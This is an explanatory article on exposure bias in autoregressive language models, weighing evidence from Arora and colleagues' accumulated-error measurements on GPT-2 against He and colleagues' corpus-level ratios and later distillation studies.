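# Does exposure bias seriously degrade language generation?

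## What exposure bias is and what the severity claim says

Exposure bias is a harm that researchers attribute to a mismatch between how language models are trained and how they generate text. During training, a model predicts each next word of text that people wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier words, some of which will be poor choices. On the usual account, this mismatch degrades the output, increasingly so as the text gets longer. Many researchers accepted that account and proposed remedies when few studies had measured the harm directly.

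### How a model learns from real text

Most language models are autoregressive. They write one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on all the tokens before it. The text already in place is the prefix. Given a prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these step-by-step probabilities multiply into a probability for the whole sentence:

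Q(w₁, …, wₙ) = Q(w₁) × Q(w₂ | w₁) × … × Q(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Q is the model, w₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over sequences, so a model loses nothing in principle by handling a sentence one token at a time. Suppose a model gives the four words of "the ship left port" probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, each given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the sentence a probability of 0.00005.

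Training raises such probabilities for real sentences. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the following loss, averaged over the training text:

L = −[ln Q(w₁) + ln Q(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln Q(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The loss for the ship sentence is about 9.9, and nearly half of it comes from "ship", the word with the lowest probability. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The perplexity here is about 12, and lower is better.

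Every prefix in this loss is a data prefix, meaning that it comes from real text. If the model gives "left" a low probability, the loss goes up, but the next prediction still starts from "the ship left". Ronald Williams and David Zipser named this procedure teacher forcing in 1989. The "teacher" is the real text, which supplies each next word regardless of what the model would have chosen.

### How a model generates text

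During generation, the model picks a token, adds it to the prefix and predicts the next token from there, without teacher forcing. After the first few steps, it is therefore working from a model prefix. The table shows the ship sentence under both procedures, assuming the model picks a bad third word.

| Step | Prefix in training | Prefix in generation | Word the model picks in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
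| 1 | (start) | (start) | the |
| 2 | the | the | ship |
| 3 | the ship | the ship | port |
| 4 | the ship left | the ship port | ? |

Real text seldom contains "the ship port", so the model has had little practice in continuing it during training. But a model can depart from the training sentence without making an error, as it would with "the ship sank". Exposure bias concerns the difference between the overall distribution of prefixes the model generates and the distribution found in real text. A model that had learned the true distribution of text perfectly would produce the same prefixes as real text, equally often, so there would be no mismatch. The size of exposure bias therefore depends on how far a model's imperfections shift its prefixes and how much worse its predictions become on those shifted prefixes.

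It also depends on the decoding method, the rule that turns predicted probabilities into a token. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random from the full predicted distribution, so a token with a probability of 0.02 comes up one time in fifty. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which does not guarantee the most probable sentence. Suppose that after "the ship" the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and "sank" 0.4, and that the best next word has a probability of 0.3 after "left" and 0.6 after "sank". Greedy decoding picks "left" and ends with a pair of words whose probability is 0.15, although the best pair starting with "sank" has a probability of 0.24. Beam search keeps several candidate sequences at once. A beam of two would find the better pair, with roughly twice the computation.

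Other methods sample from an altered distribution. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities (at 0.5, a split of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.94 and 0.06), and a temperature above 1 flattens them. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

These choices change the kind of fault that appears. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the start of a Wikipedia passage about the Union blockade of Savannah. With greedy decoding, the model kept repeating one sentence about the breaking of the blockade. With sampling at a temperature of 1.2, it didn't loop, but it invented a "Battle of Camp Amish" at which General Grant was arrested. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) relied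 mainly on ancestral sampling for their measurements. They reasoned that methods like top-k reduce diversity to get cleaner prefixes, and so could hide the problem they wanted to measure.

### The original claim and its two parts

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (2015) brought the argument to text generation in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which covered image captioning among other tasks. They argued that one wrong choice can lead a model into a state very different from those it visited in training, where it makes more bad choices, so early mistakes "can be quickly amplified". Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They called generation "very brittle" and wrote that errors "will quickly accumulate", although in the abstract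 they wrote only that errors "may" accumulate. For language tasks, both teams supported the claim mostly indirectly, by showing that models trained partly on their own output scored higher. The texts were also short. Ranzato and colleagues capped headlines and captions at 15 words and translations at 25.

The idea is older than its use for text. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, traced it to a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, which Dean Pomerleau's neural network steered from camera images. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau warned that such a network needs examples of how to return to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, explained that a person demonstrating good driving keeps the van in the middle of the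 lane, so the network never sees what to do when it has drifted. Pomerleau therefore used a computer to shift and rotate each camera image into 14 extra views, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and worked out the correct steering for each.

Teacher forcing is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. Arora and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to the simplest version, behavior cloning, and borrowed from that field a worst-case bound under which total error grows with the square of the length. The parallel is limited because geometry can determine the right steering for a van that has drifted a meter to the left, but nothing comparable determines the right next word after a botched sentence. Ranzato and colleagues noted that computing that word is generally intractable. Chiang and Chen also questioned how much a growth rate that matters over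 very many steps applies to captions and translations, which end after a few dozen words.

The claim as stated in 2015 was too loose to test, so He and colleagues divided it in two:

1. Model prefixes make the text that follows worse than data prefixes do.
2. The damage grows as the generated text gets longer.

The same experiment can test both parts. A model continues passages of real text and passages of its own text, and we measure how much better it does with the real text. The average gap tests the first part, and the change in the gap as the passages get longer tests the second. If the model scored 5 percent lower when continuing 20 tokens of its own text, and still 5 percent lower when continuing 100, that would confirm the first part and contradict the second.

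### How to measure "worse"

Some measurements score whole passages. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known score of this type for machine translation. It counts how many of the n-grams in a translation (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in human reference translations, and caps the credit for each n-gram at the most times it occurs in any single reference. In the paper's example, a system outputs "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words match, so the precision would be 7/7 without the cap, but the reference contains "the" only twice, so the capped precision is 2/7.

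BLEU pools these counts over a whole test set, usually for n from 1 to 4, and takes the geometric mean of the precisions. Precisions of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU also lowers the score of output that is shorter than the references.

Open-ended writing has no reference answer because a prompt can lead almost anywhere, so He and colleagues compared 10,000 generated passages with 10,000 real ones. Corpus BLEU here means the average overlap of short word sequences between generated passages and a large set of real passages. It doesn't measure whether a passage follows sensibly from its own prefix, so a fluent continuation on the wrong subject can score well.

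The other family of measurements compares probabilities for a single next word. Let P be the true distribution and Q the model's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with each word weighted by how often it truly occurs:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)]

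KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping P and Q changes the result. Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, R = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

Suppose only "left" and "sank" can follow "the ship", and each truly occurs half the time. The table gives the three distances for a model that favors "left" too much and for one that almost rules out "sank".

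| Distance from the truth (0.5, 0.5) | Model gives 0.9 and 0.1 | Model gives 0.999 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.51 | 2.76 |

Total variation is at most 1 and Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), but KL divergence has no upper limit. It rises steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a word that does occur, so the same model can look much worse by KL divergence than by the other two measures.

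Under teacher forcing, the average training loss equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of whole sentences and the model's, plus a constant that the model cannot affect, so minimizing one minimizes the other. He and colleagues pointed out that ancestral sampling draws from this same model distribution, and concluded that training on data prefixes does not by itself make the objective "biased". This is a fair point about the target of training, but it leaves open how a model behaves when it falls short of that target, as every real model does.

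### Two questions to keep apart

Whether exposure bias is large is a separate question from whether another training method produces better text. He and colleagues insisted on this distinction because evidence that another method works better can easily be mistaken for evidence that exposure bias is large. Ranzato and colleagues, for example, named two drawbacks of standard training, exposure bias and a loss computed on single words even though researchers judge the finished text by scores such as BLEU. Their method addressed both at once, by training on the model's own words and by optimizing the final score directly, so its better results cannot show how much of the gain came from either change.

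The inference is just as weak in the other direction. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text train a generator against a second network that learns to tell its output from real writing, so they don't need teacher forcing. Caccia and colleagues, in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), compared them with maximum-likelihood models over a range of temperatures and found that the maximum-likelihood models offered the better trade-off between quality and diversity. That result gave He and colleagues a reason to doubt that exposure bias was serious, but GANs could also have done worse because of other weaknesses. A model without exposure bias can still be bad. For example, a model that draws each word independently of the words before it has no exposure bias but produces nonsense.

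Arora and colleagues hold that exposure bias is a serious problem. When GPT-2 generated text by ancestral sampling, they measured about 39 percent more accumulated error than its error rate on real text would produce over the same length, and the excess grew as the text got longer. Tianxing He and colleagues hold that the problem is limited, because replacing model-generated prefixes with prefixes from real data improved their automatic measurements by only about 1 or 2 percent, and the gap did not grow much as the prefixes lengthened to 100 tokens.

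## The case that exposure bias is serious

Arora and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had credited their remedies with reducing exposure bias without measuring it. They set out to use concepts from imitation learning to define the harm precisely enough to measure it. They make the strongest case that exposure bias is serious, because they both give a reason to expect errors to compound and measure how much they compounded in GPT-2.

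### Text generation as imitation learning

Imitation learning deals with tasks in which each decision changes the situation the learner faces next. Every element of such a task has a counterpart in text generation. The table compares the two, using Pomerleau's self-driving van as the imitation learning example.

| Term in imitation learning | Driving | Writing text |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the camera shows | The prefix |
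| Action | A steering angle | The next token |
| Policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) | The steering network | The language model |
| Expert | The human driver | The oracle, meaning the source treated as the true distribution of text |
| Transition (how an action leads to the next state) | The van moves and the view changes | The new token joins the end of the prefix |

The result of each step is easier to predict in writing than in driving. Adding "left" to "the ship" always gives "the ship left", whereas a van's next position depends on the road surface and the wind as well as the steering. Once generation has begun, only the choice of tokens determines which prefixes the model receives as input.

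Ideally, a learner would minimize its errors in the states that its own actions lead to. That requires an expert who can judge what to do in those states, and language model training usually has no such expert. Behavior cloning instead uses a recording of the expert. It treats each recorded state and the action that followed as a separate example, and minimizes the error over those examples. For text, the recording is the training corpus, the states are prefixes from the corpus, and the actions are the tokens that came next. If the error on each example is −ln Q(w | prefix), the total is the maximum-likelihood loss, so teacher forcing is behavior cloning with this measure of error.

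Even the oracle has a positive loss under this formula, because nobody can predict the next word of real text with certainty. In their analysis, Arora and colleagues therefore subtracted the oracle's loss, which leaves KL(P‖Q) as the error after each prefix, where P is the oracle's next-word distribution and Q is the model's. This gives the oracle zero error and doesn't change which model is best.

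The average of this error over data prefixes at step t is εₜ, and the average of εₜ over all T steps of a passage is ε. The model's total error over T tokens of real text is therefore Tε. The regret R(T) is the model's total error over text that it generated itself, calculated by averaging the error over model prefixes at each step and adding up the steps. If model prefixes do no harm, R(T) equals Tε.

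### How one mistake could spoil the rest

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed how far a behavior-cloned policy can fall behind its expert. Arora and colleagues applied their upper limit to language models and set a lower limit beside it:

Tε ≤ R(T) ≤ T²ε

At the lower limit, errors don't compound, so the model has an average error of ε at each of T steps, whether the prefix is real text or its own output. The upper limit describes a model that never recovers from its first mistake. To derive it, we assign each step a loss of 0 if the model acts correctly and 1 if it makes a mistake, so that εₜ is the chance of a mistake at step t on real text.

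1. Until its first mistake, the model is still in states that the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ.
2. In the worst case, every later step is also a mistake. The cost is then 1 for step t and 1 for each step after it, which is never more than T.
3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding over all steps gives a total of at most ε₁T + ε₂T + … + εₜT, where the last term is for the final step.
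4. The errors ε₁, ε₂ and so on add up to Tε, so the total is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

If a model makes one mistake per thousand tokens of real text, the lower limit over 500 tokens is half a mistake and the upper limit is 250 mistakes. A more careful count in step 2 would reduce the upper limit to about 125, because a mistake near the end can affect only the few tokens after it, but the upper limit would still grow with the square of the length.

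Nearly all of that growth comes from the assumption that the model never recovers. That assumption is reasonable for a van in a ditch, but it is a worst case for a language model, and theorists have since found conditions that remove the dependence on length altogether. The theory allows any growth from linear to quadratic, so it shows how badly errors could compound but not that they will.

The derivation also needs a cost that cannot exceed 1. Arora and colleagues say they assume an error tied to such a cost, but they then measure KL divergence, which has no upper limit. Even a passage of two words can exceed the limit they derive. Suppose the oracle is certain of each next word, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9 after real text. The error is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, at both steps, so the upper limit is 2² × 0.105 = 0.42. One time in ten, the model writes a wrong first word.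 If it then gives the oracle's next word a probability of only 0.001, its error there is 6.9. The regret is 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.89, more than twice the supposed limit.

KL divergence can also be too small for the theorem, which requires the measured error to be at least as large as the chance of a mistake. If two words are equally likely and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is only 0.02, although the model and the oracle would choose different words at least 10 percent of the time. So when researchers use KL divergence, the inequality is a guide to what might happen and not a proven limit, though the measurements themselves don't depend on it.

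### Accumulated error and excess error

Arora and colleagues defined two quantities. Accumulated error up to length l divides the regret by the average error per step on real text:

AccErr(l) = R(l) / ε(l)

Its unit is one token's worth of ordinary error. If errors don't compound, its value at 100 tokens is 100. Excess accumulated error expresses the surplus as a percentage:

ExAccErr(l) = [R(l) − l × ε(l)] / [l × ε(l)] × 100%

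Suppose a model has an error of 0.20 at every step when it continues real text, and we measure it over four tokens. When it continues its own text, the error is still 0.20 at the first token, because the prompt is real, but it rises after that.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after real text | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Error after the model's own text | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 1.04 |

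The accumulated error is 1.04 / 0.20 = 5.2, so in four tokens the model has made as much error as it would make in 5.2 tokens of real text. The excess is (1.04 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 30 percent. By the fourth token the model's error is already 60 percent above normal, but the excess for the whole passage is lower because it includes the early tokens, where the error was smaller.

### The GPT-2 experiment

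Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The true distribution of English text is unknown, so they used a GPT-2 model further trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for the oracle. They cut the articles into sequences of 512 tokens and used the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt. They let GPT-2 continue 20,000 of these prompts until the text reached 512 tokens or the model ended it, and repeated this with six decoding settings.

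Besides the excess error, the table gives three of their measures of the text itself: the repetition score for four-token sequences, the share of tokens that had appeared in the previous 128, and the number of different tokens in the output.

| Decoding | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences | Repeated tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.899 | 0.442 | 7,833 |
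| Beam search (5 candidates) | 69.72% | 0.809 | 0.406 | 10,966 |
| Ancestral sampling | 39.37% | 0.188 | 0.255 | 23,729 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.156 | 0.227 | 25,225 |
| Top-k (k = 100) | 35.37% | 0.169 | 0.241 | 26,251 |
| Top-p (p = 0.94) | 48.71% | 0.222 | 0.274 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.027 | 0.434 | 28,739 |

(A caption in the same paper gives greedy decoding an excess of over 70 percent, which doesn't match the 60.96 percent in its results.)

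The excess was substantial under every setting. The 39 percent figure for ancestral sampling is the most directly relevant to exposure bias, because this method adds no distortion of its own.

Arora and colleagues also reported that accumulated error grew "near-quadratically" with length while the excess percentage grew almost linearly, and they took this as confirmation of the theory. The two descriptions are consistent, but "near-quadratically" suggests faster growth than the percentages imply. If the excess rises linearly to 39 percent at 500 tokens, accumulated error at that length is about 700, compared with 500 if errors don't compound and 250,000 at the upper limit. Going from 250 to 500 tokens then multiplies accumulated error by about 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth.

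Error that grows in a straight line is still a problem for long texts. The figure of 39 percent is an average over the whole passage, so on the same assumption GPT-2's error on the last few tokens would be nearly 80 percent above its level on real text. If the line continued to 1,000 tokens, the average excess over the whole passage would approach 80 percent. Such a model would keep getting worse for as long as it wrote, as Bengio and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues had feared.

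How much of the 39 percent comes from exposure bias depends partly on the oracle, which had extra training on WikiText-103 that GPT-2 did not. When GPT-2 continues a Wikipedia passage, it may drift from encyclopedia prose toward ordinary web prose. The gap between its predictions and the oracle's could then grow even if the writing got no worse. The oracle's predictions are also a doubtful standard for garbled passages, because its training data contained few of them, so the measured error could be too high or too low.

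### What perplexity leaves out

The same experiment suggests how a model can do well on standard tests and still write badly. Researchers compute perplexity on real text, so it measures the model's predictions only after data prefixes, not after model prefixes. Apart from a constant for the oracle's own uncertainty, the logarithm of perplexity equals the average error per step, ε.

Arora and colleagues checked this by correlating log perplexity with two measures of GPT-2's error. The correlation was 0.9997 with average error per step on real text, but only 0.4003 with regret divided by length, which is the average error per step on generated text. The high correlation follows almost directly from the algebra relating the two quantities. The low one is more informative because it means that GPT-2's error changed with length differently on its own text than on real text. But they calculated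 these quantities up to successive lengths for one model, so the result doesn't establish that models with lower perplexity fail to have lower regret, which would take many models to test.

Their practical example was GPT-2. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 37.5, which they considered low, even though it hadn't been trained on that dataset. With greedy decoding, however, it soon began to repeat itself.

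### Do the decoding results show that accumulated error spoils the text?

The evidence so far concerns predictions, but readers care about the text. Arora and colleagues connected the two by pointing out that decoding methods with less excess error also produced better text. Their results support this for repetition. From temperature 1.2 up to top-p, repetition increases with excess error, and greedy decoding and beam search produce far more of it than any kind of sampling.

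On repeated tokens, greedy decoding comes closest to human text (0.442 against 0.434), and the sampling methods repeat themselves much less than people do, so a lower score is not always better. None of the scores measures whether the text is true or makes sense. Sampling at temperature 1.2 had the least excess error, but it produced the text in which General Grant is arrested at an invented battle.

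Arora and colleagues argued that accumulated error was the likely cause of the differences in quality. The average error per step, ε, doesn't depend on the decoding method, which in their view "rules out the role of modeling and model training" in the bad text.

Their premise is correct, but only because they defined ε as an average over data prefixes, which come from real text and so involve no decoding. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a decoding method can damage text even when the model has no error. If a source produces the words "heads" and "tails" by flipping a coin that lands on heads 60 percent of the time, a model that has learned this source perfectly has zero error after every prefix, including prefixes it generated, so no error accumulates. Greedy decoding from that model still writes "heads" forever. Some of the repetition in greedy text may arise in the same way, because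 always choosing the most probable word is a poor way to imitate a varied source.

All six settings used the same model, so the comparison cannot rule out training as a cause. It also cannot show that teacher forcing was the cause, which would require a second model trained differently. Repetition may also come first and raise the error, since a passage that repeats one sentence is an unusual prefix, and GPT-2 and the oracle may predict different continuations for it.

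The differences among the sampling methods do not fully fit the usual account, in which an unlikely word sets off further mistakes. Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes unlikely words more common, but it reduced the excess error from 39 to 25 percent. With top-p sampling at 0.94, which removes the least likely words, the excess instead rose to 49 percent. Top-k sampling, which also removes unlikely words, did reduce it slightly. Arora and colleagues conjectured that some randomness keeps the model from always choosing the most likely token, and so helps it avoid prefixes that would lead to bad text later. If they are right, much of the accumulated error in GPT-2 comes from text that is too predictable, and stray bad words matter less than the usual account implies.

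### How later researchers have used the measure

Researchers have since adopted excess accumulated error to study knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The measure suits this task because the student's goal is to match the teacher, so the teacher can serve as the oracle and researchers don't need a stand-in for the true distribution of text. The student's KL divergence from the teacher on student-written text replaces regret, and the same divergence on teacher-written text replaces error on real text. These studies also compare training methods, which Arora and colleagues did not do.

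Several studies found the growth expected under the severe view. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million, and sampled ten responses to each instruction in their test set. With the standard training methods, the excess kept growing as the responses got longer. With their own method, which trains the student on text sampled largely from the student itself, the excess was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. In *PromptKD*, Kim, Jang and Yang (2024) also saw the excess grow with length under most methods. It stayed close to zero under their own method, which uses the student's responses and adjusts the teacher to the student's level.

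The pattern extends beyond GPT-2. In *LLMR*, Li, Hao and Mou (2024) used a teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with 220 million from another family of models, and tested them on everyday conversation. Students trained to minimize KL divergence had a high excess. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the excess began low but grew with length. It stayed low when the student generated its own responses and was trained on a reward based on the teacher's probabilities. Li and colleagues noted that the excess can pass 100 percent and attributed this to KL divergence having no upper limit. But the excess could pass 100 percent with any error measure, bounded or not, because the total error on generated text only has to be more than double the total on the teacher's text.

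Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most specific figures in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*. They distilled models that answer questions about images and measured the excess on 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. For conventionally trained students, with or without a teacher, the excess rose quickly and then leveled off at around 30 percent. Their method also trains the student to match the teacher's prediction after a token the student has just sampled. With it, the excess stayed between −10 and 10 percent.

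Leveling off at 30 percent is a very different result from rising in a straight line to 39 percent. If the excess settles at 30 percent, each further token brings about 1.3 times the normal error, so total error grows in proportion to length. This supports the claim that model prefixes make predictions worse, but counts against the claim that the damage keeps growing. The students in this study were newer and larger than the smallest GPT-2, and they were describing an image, which they could still use however bad the text became. Either difference might explain why their errors stopped compounding.

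The negative values also show that Tε is a baseline for comparison, not a true minimum. Arora and colleagues treated it as the least error a model could make on its own text, but Chen and colleagues' students sometimes made less. So did students in Kim and colleagues' experiment that had trained on their own responses with a method called GKD. A student can fit the teacher more closely on the kind of text it writes itself than on the teacher's text. Chen's and Kim's teams both interpreted a negative value as a sign that a mismatch remains, but in the other direction.

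The excess is a ratio, so it is also a poor guide to which model is better. Suppose one student has a total error of 20 on the teacher's text and 26 on its own, and another has 30 on both. The first has an excess of 30 percent and the second has none, but the first has less error on both kinds of text. A training method can reduce the excess by making the student worse at continuing the teacher's text.

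A lower excess doesn't always mean that a method gave the student practice with its own text, either. In Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues' *DistillLens* (2026), the student learned from fixed text, as in ordinary distillation, but also had to match the teacher's intermediate layers, where a model forms provisional predictions before its final one. The excess was lower than with standard distillation, even though the student never trained on its own text. Dhakal and colleagues regard the result as a reduction in exposure bias. It also means that the excess depends on how well the student has learned the task in general, so a high value can't be attributed to data prefixes alone.

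A large excess can coincide with a modest difference in a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues added their training on sampled tokens, the student's average score on six benchmarks of image understanding rose from 64.3 to 66.4. Many of those questions need only a word or two in reply, which leaves errors little room to build up, so the gain might be larger for long answers. But an excess of 30 percent measures how far two sets of predicted probabilities diverge, and doesn't mean that the text is 30 percent worse.

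## The case that the effect is small, from corpus-level scores

Arora and colleagues measured how far GPT-2's predictions departed from an oracle's. Tianxing He and colleagues examined the generated text instead. They reasoned that if model-written prefixes harm a model's output, it should write much better when it continues real text than when it continues its own. This comparison needs only one trained model, so differences between training methods can't distort it. It also needs no oracle, because real passages serve as the standard.

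They found few earlier attempts to measure the harm directly, and thought some of those measured something else. Yifan Xu and colleagues, for example, had compared a model's performance on its training text with its performance on unseen text. The model generated neither text, so the difference shows how well it generalizes, not how well it performs when it continues from its own output.

### Reading the samples

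First, He and colleagues read what a model wrote after different prefixes. They used a transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, and gave it the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia article about "Angel of Death", a song by the metal band Slayer. In one sample they added the next 100 tokens of the article. The model then wrote that the song was on the band's compilation albums and that critics had praised it.

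In the other sample, the model wrote the 100 tokens itself. It moved the song from a 1986 album to a 2004 album called "Blood Rush", then continued by saying that the song came out as a single in Europe in June 2005. The two continuations are equally fluent, and He and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in quality across their samples. But the second continuation extends a false history the model had already begun, and a reader who judged only the fluency of the last sentence would miss this.

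They repeated the exercise with an LSTM, an older type of network that keeps a running summary of the text so far. After 100 tokens of real text about women's football in Africa, it soon produced "howell's wife italia was on win". A weak model can write nonsense almost immediately after real text, so its own earlier output can explain little of that nonsense.

### From prefixes to a ratio

A few samples cannot reveal a difference of a few percent, or show whether the difference grows with length. He and colleagues therefore turned the comparison into a measurement with four steps:

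1. Take a prompt of 20 tokens from real text.
2. Add a prefix of l tokens. For a data prefix, use the real text that follows the prompt. For a model prefix, let the model generate the tokens.
3. Let the model continue for another 20 tokens.
4. Score only those last 20 tokens, by comparing 10,000 continuations with 10,000 real passages from the same position in the text.

They called the resulting ratio EB-M:

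EB-M(l) = score of continuations of data prefixes / score of continuations of model prefixes

The M stands for "marginal", because the score is computed over all the continuations together, regardless of which prefix each one followed. A ratio of 1 means model prefixes do no measurable harm, and 1.05 means the model scores 5 percent higher after real text. Serious exposure bias would put the ratio well above 1, and damage that builds up would make it rise with l.

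He and colleagues used ancestral sampling because methods such as top-k could hide the harm. Those methods also have settings to tune, such as the value of k, which would have complicated the comparison.

The scoring also required a lot of real text that the model had never seen, because a model scored against its own training data could do well by reproducing memorized phrases. WikiText-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Arora and colleagues also used, has about 1.8 million sentences for training but only about 4,000 for testing, too few to provide 10,000 reference passages. He and colleagues therefore trained the model on half of the training text and kept the other half for scoring.

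The model trained on only part of the data had a perplexity of 27.8 on the test text, compared with 24.0 for the same design trained on all of it. A weaker model should write poorer prefixes, so training on less data probably didn't make the effect of exposure bias look smaller than it was.

### The preprints of 2019 and 2020

The first version of *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation* (2019) differed a good deal from the published paper and used the name EB-M for a different ratio. He, Zhang and colleagues pooled the model's predictions for one position across many prefixes and measured how far the resulting mix of words was from the mix in real text. They did this once with prefixes generated by the model and once with prefixes from the data, then divided the first distance by the second.

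They then rejected this measure, using an example language of two words, A and B. Real texts are "A A" or "B B", each half the time. The model always starts with A, but it has learned perfectly that the second word repeats the first.

| Prefixes | Second words the model produces | Distance from real text (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data (half A, half B) | Half A, half B | 0 |
| Model (always A) | Always A | 0.5 |

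The ratio is 0.5 divided by 0, which is infinite, although the model continues every prefix correctly and its only fault is that it never starts with B. In an experiment, models trained by methods meant to avoid exposure bias also had almost the same ratios as a model trained with teacher forcing. He and colleagues concluded that the measure mostly reflected the difference between the two sets of prefixes, which exists for any imperfect model.

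In a revision of April 2020, they scored whole continuations with corpus BLEU and divided the score after prefixes from real text by the score after prefixes from the model. This ratio, EB-bleu, has the same form as the later EB-M, but they used no prompt, so the model generated its prefixes from scratch. With prefixes of 30 tokens, the transformer scored 55.82 after real text and 55.12 after its own, on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratio is 1.013, so the score was 1.3 percent higher after real text. The LSTM's ratios ranged from 1.016 to 1.023.

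EB-bleu still pools the continuations, so a difference in subject matter can affect it. Without a prompt, the model may write about a different mix of subjects from Wikipedia's, and its continuations will reflect that mix. Part of the 1 to 2 percent may therefore have come from the difference in subjects.

### The published results

He et al. published the final version in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They now started both kinds of text with the same real prompt, to keep the subjects comparable, and used four scores in addition to BLEU.

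Two of these also measure quality by comparing generated text with real text. NIST resembles BLEU but gives more credit for matching rare word sequences, and METEOR can also match synonyms and related forms of a word. The other two measure variety. Backward BLEU scores the real passages using the generated ones as references, so it falls when the generated text lacks phrases that people use. Entropy measures how evenly the generated text is spread over different word sequences.

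The table gives the transformer's ratios for each prefix length. The last row is a control in which the researchers shuffled the words of the data prefix.

| Score | 20 tokens | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| NIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| METEOR | 1.003 | 1.002 | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.004 |
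| Backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.005 | 1.006 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| Entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BLEU, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 | 1.112 |

At 40 tokens, for example, the BLEU score, now on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.388 after data prefixes and 0.387 after model prefixes. The ratio is 0.388 / 0.387 = 1.003, so data prefixes improved the score by about a quarter of one percent. Across ten runs with different random seeds, the ratio varied by about 0.003 around this average, which is as large as the effect.

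Every ratio for model prefixes is between 0.998 and 1.010, and the LSTM's are between 0.999 and 1.006. He et al. summarized their automatic results as a loss of 1 or 2 percent, but the upper part of that range comes from EB-C, their measure of next-word predictions. The loss on the corpus-level scores alone is at most 1 percent and often too small to detect.

These ratios are lower than those in the preprint, especially for the LSTM, whose BLEU ratios fell from about 1.02 to between 1.002 and 1.005. We would expect this drop if differences in subject had inflated the earlier figures. But the prompt may not be the only reason, because the transformer's BLEU scores also fell, from about 55 to about 39 on a scale of 0 to 100, which suggests that other details of the scoring had changed.

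The effect remained small when He et al. changed the settings. They tried continuations of 10 and 30 tokens, a smaller set of 1,000 references, and top-k sampling with k = 40, and the ratios stayed at or below about 1.01.

### The one score that rises

Four of the five scores show no meaningful growth between 20 and 100 tokens. The ratio for the fifth, backward BLEU, rises from 1.002 to 1.010. This increase is at least twice the variation between runs, and each figure is an average of ten runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. He et al. wrote that the gap "does not become much larger" with length, which is accurate but does not rule out this slow increase.

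Part of the rise in the ratio comes from dividing by a smaller score. Between 30 and 60 tokens, backward BLEU fell from 0.374 to 0.301 after data prefixes and from 0.371 to 0.299 after model prefixes. The gap between them narrowed from 0.003 to 0.002, but the smaller divisor kept the ratio from falling with it.

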